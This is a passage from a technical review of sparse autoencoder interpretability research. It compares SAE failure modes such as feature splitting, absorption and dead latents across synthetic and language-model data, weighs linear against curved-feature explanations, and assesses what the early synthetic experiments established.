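| No identifiable number of features | Fixed, well-separated directions | Partly. Features crowded into a plane gave different dictionaries in different runs, and small dictionaries learned blends | Moderate, because undertraining also contributed |
| Feature splitting | Features that rarely occurred together and had no close neighbours; a score that ignored extra latents | Yes. Features that always occurred in pairs gave combined latents, and points on a circle gave ever shorter arcs | Moderate, because it is unclear which mechanism dominates in language models |
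| Feature absorption | No feature that implied another; a score that ignored when latents fired | Yes, with only four features | Strong |
| Dead latents | Easy training; a belief that latents die only when they are surplus | Yes. They appeared with four features for every latent | Strong |
| Dense latents | No very common features; limits on average L0 that allow some latents to fire constantly | A calculation predicts pairs of dense latents for a signal that is usually present | Good for language models, indirect for synthetic data |
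| Shrinkage | A score that ignored the size of activations | No change is necessary, because the L1 penalty already causes it in the original data | Strong, because it follows from the loss |
| Large reconstruction errors | Exact sums of a few features, without noise and with enough latents | Partly. Noise, missing latents and more active features all increase the error | Moderate, because the share due to each cause is unknown |

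More realistic data alone would not have revealed all of these problems. Detecting absorption and shrinkage would also have required a better score than the MMCS, and detecting dead latents would have required a different experiment that varied the training procedure while keeping the number of features fixed.

### Two general diagnoses

One view is that the synthetic data were too simple and that researchers can fix them. The best evidence is that the surprises appear when researchers add the missing properties, even though every feature is still a fixed direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and place the bottleneck in the SAEs and their training. If they are right, researchers should keep improving SAEs on synthetic data and then check the improvements on language models.

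The other view is that a language model has no fixed list of sparse linear features to recover. Its representations may form curves and surfaces, as days and colours seem to in Llama 3.1 8B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also mention the Minkowski representation hypothesis, according to which representations fill polytopes (shapes with corners and flat faces) because transformers take averages weighted by softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If either idea is right, a dictionary may be a useful approximation, but no particular size or set of directions will be correct.

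This second view easily explains why splitting has no known end and why dictionaries differ between runs, but both can also happen when a definite list of features exists. Splitting may continue because the dictionary is still too small to contain the whole list, and Gerasimov and colleagues' crowded features were not recovered consistently even though there were exactly 100 of them.

SynthSAEBench cannot rule out the second view either. It shows that SAEs can fail when features are fixed directions, so nonlinear features are not necessary to explain the failures. But SAEs may handle linear features badly and also be applied to models whose features are only partly linear.

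Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing the hypotheses by building synthetic data under each one and seeing which dataset best reproduces how SAEs behave during training on a language model. The comparison would be most informative where the hypotheses imply different results, such as how the loss falls as a dictionary grows or how many latents reappear with a new seed. Scoring SAEs on curved features would need a new measure, because a curved feature has no single correct direction.

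### In defence of the early experiments

The early experiments supported the modest claim that an SAE can recover features in superposition when the data are sparse sums of directions. This was uncertain in 2022, and the later results do not contradict it. In the experiments on hedging and L0, SAEs still recovered every feature when they had enough latents and the right sparsity.

The researchers also acknowledged the limits of their data. Several of the possible mismatches Conjecture listed, including noise and features without a single direction, became research topics.

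Synthetic tests also led to lasting improvements. Bricken and colleagues adopted the pre-encoder bias, the c in the introduction's SAE formulas, after it helped on synthetic data, and it is still common in SAEs. Researchers later used synthetic tests to find the cause of absorption and to try Matryoshka SAEs for the first time.

The defence is less convincing for the attempts to count a language model's features, because they needed more than proof that recovery was possible. They assumed that dead latents and agreement between dictionaries would mean the same thing in a language model as in the synthetic data. Conjecture's tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features depended on that assumption.
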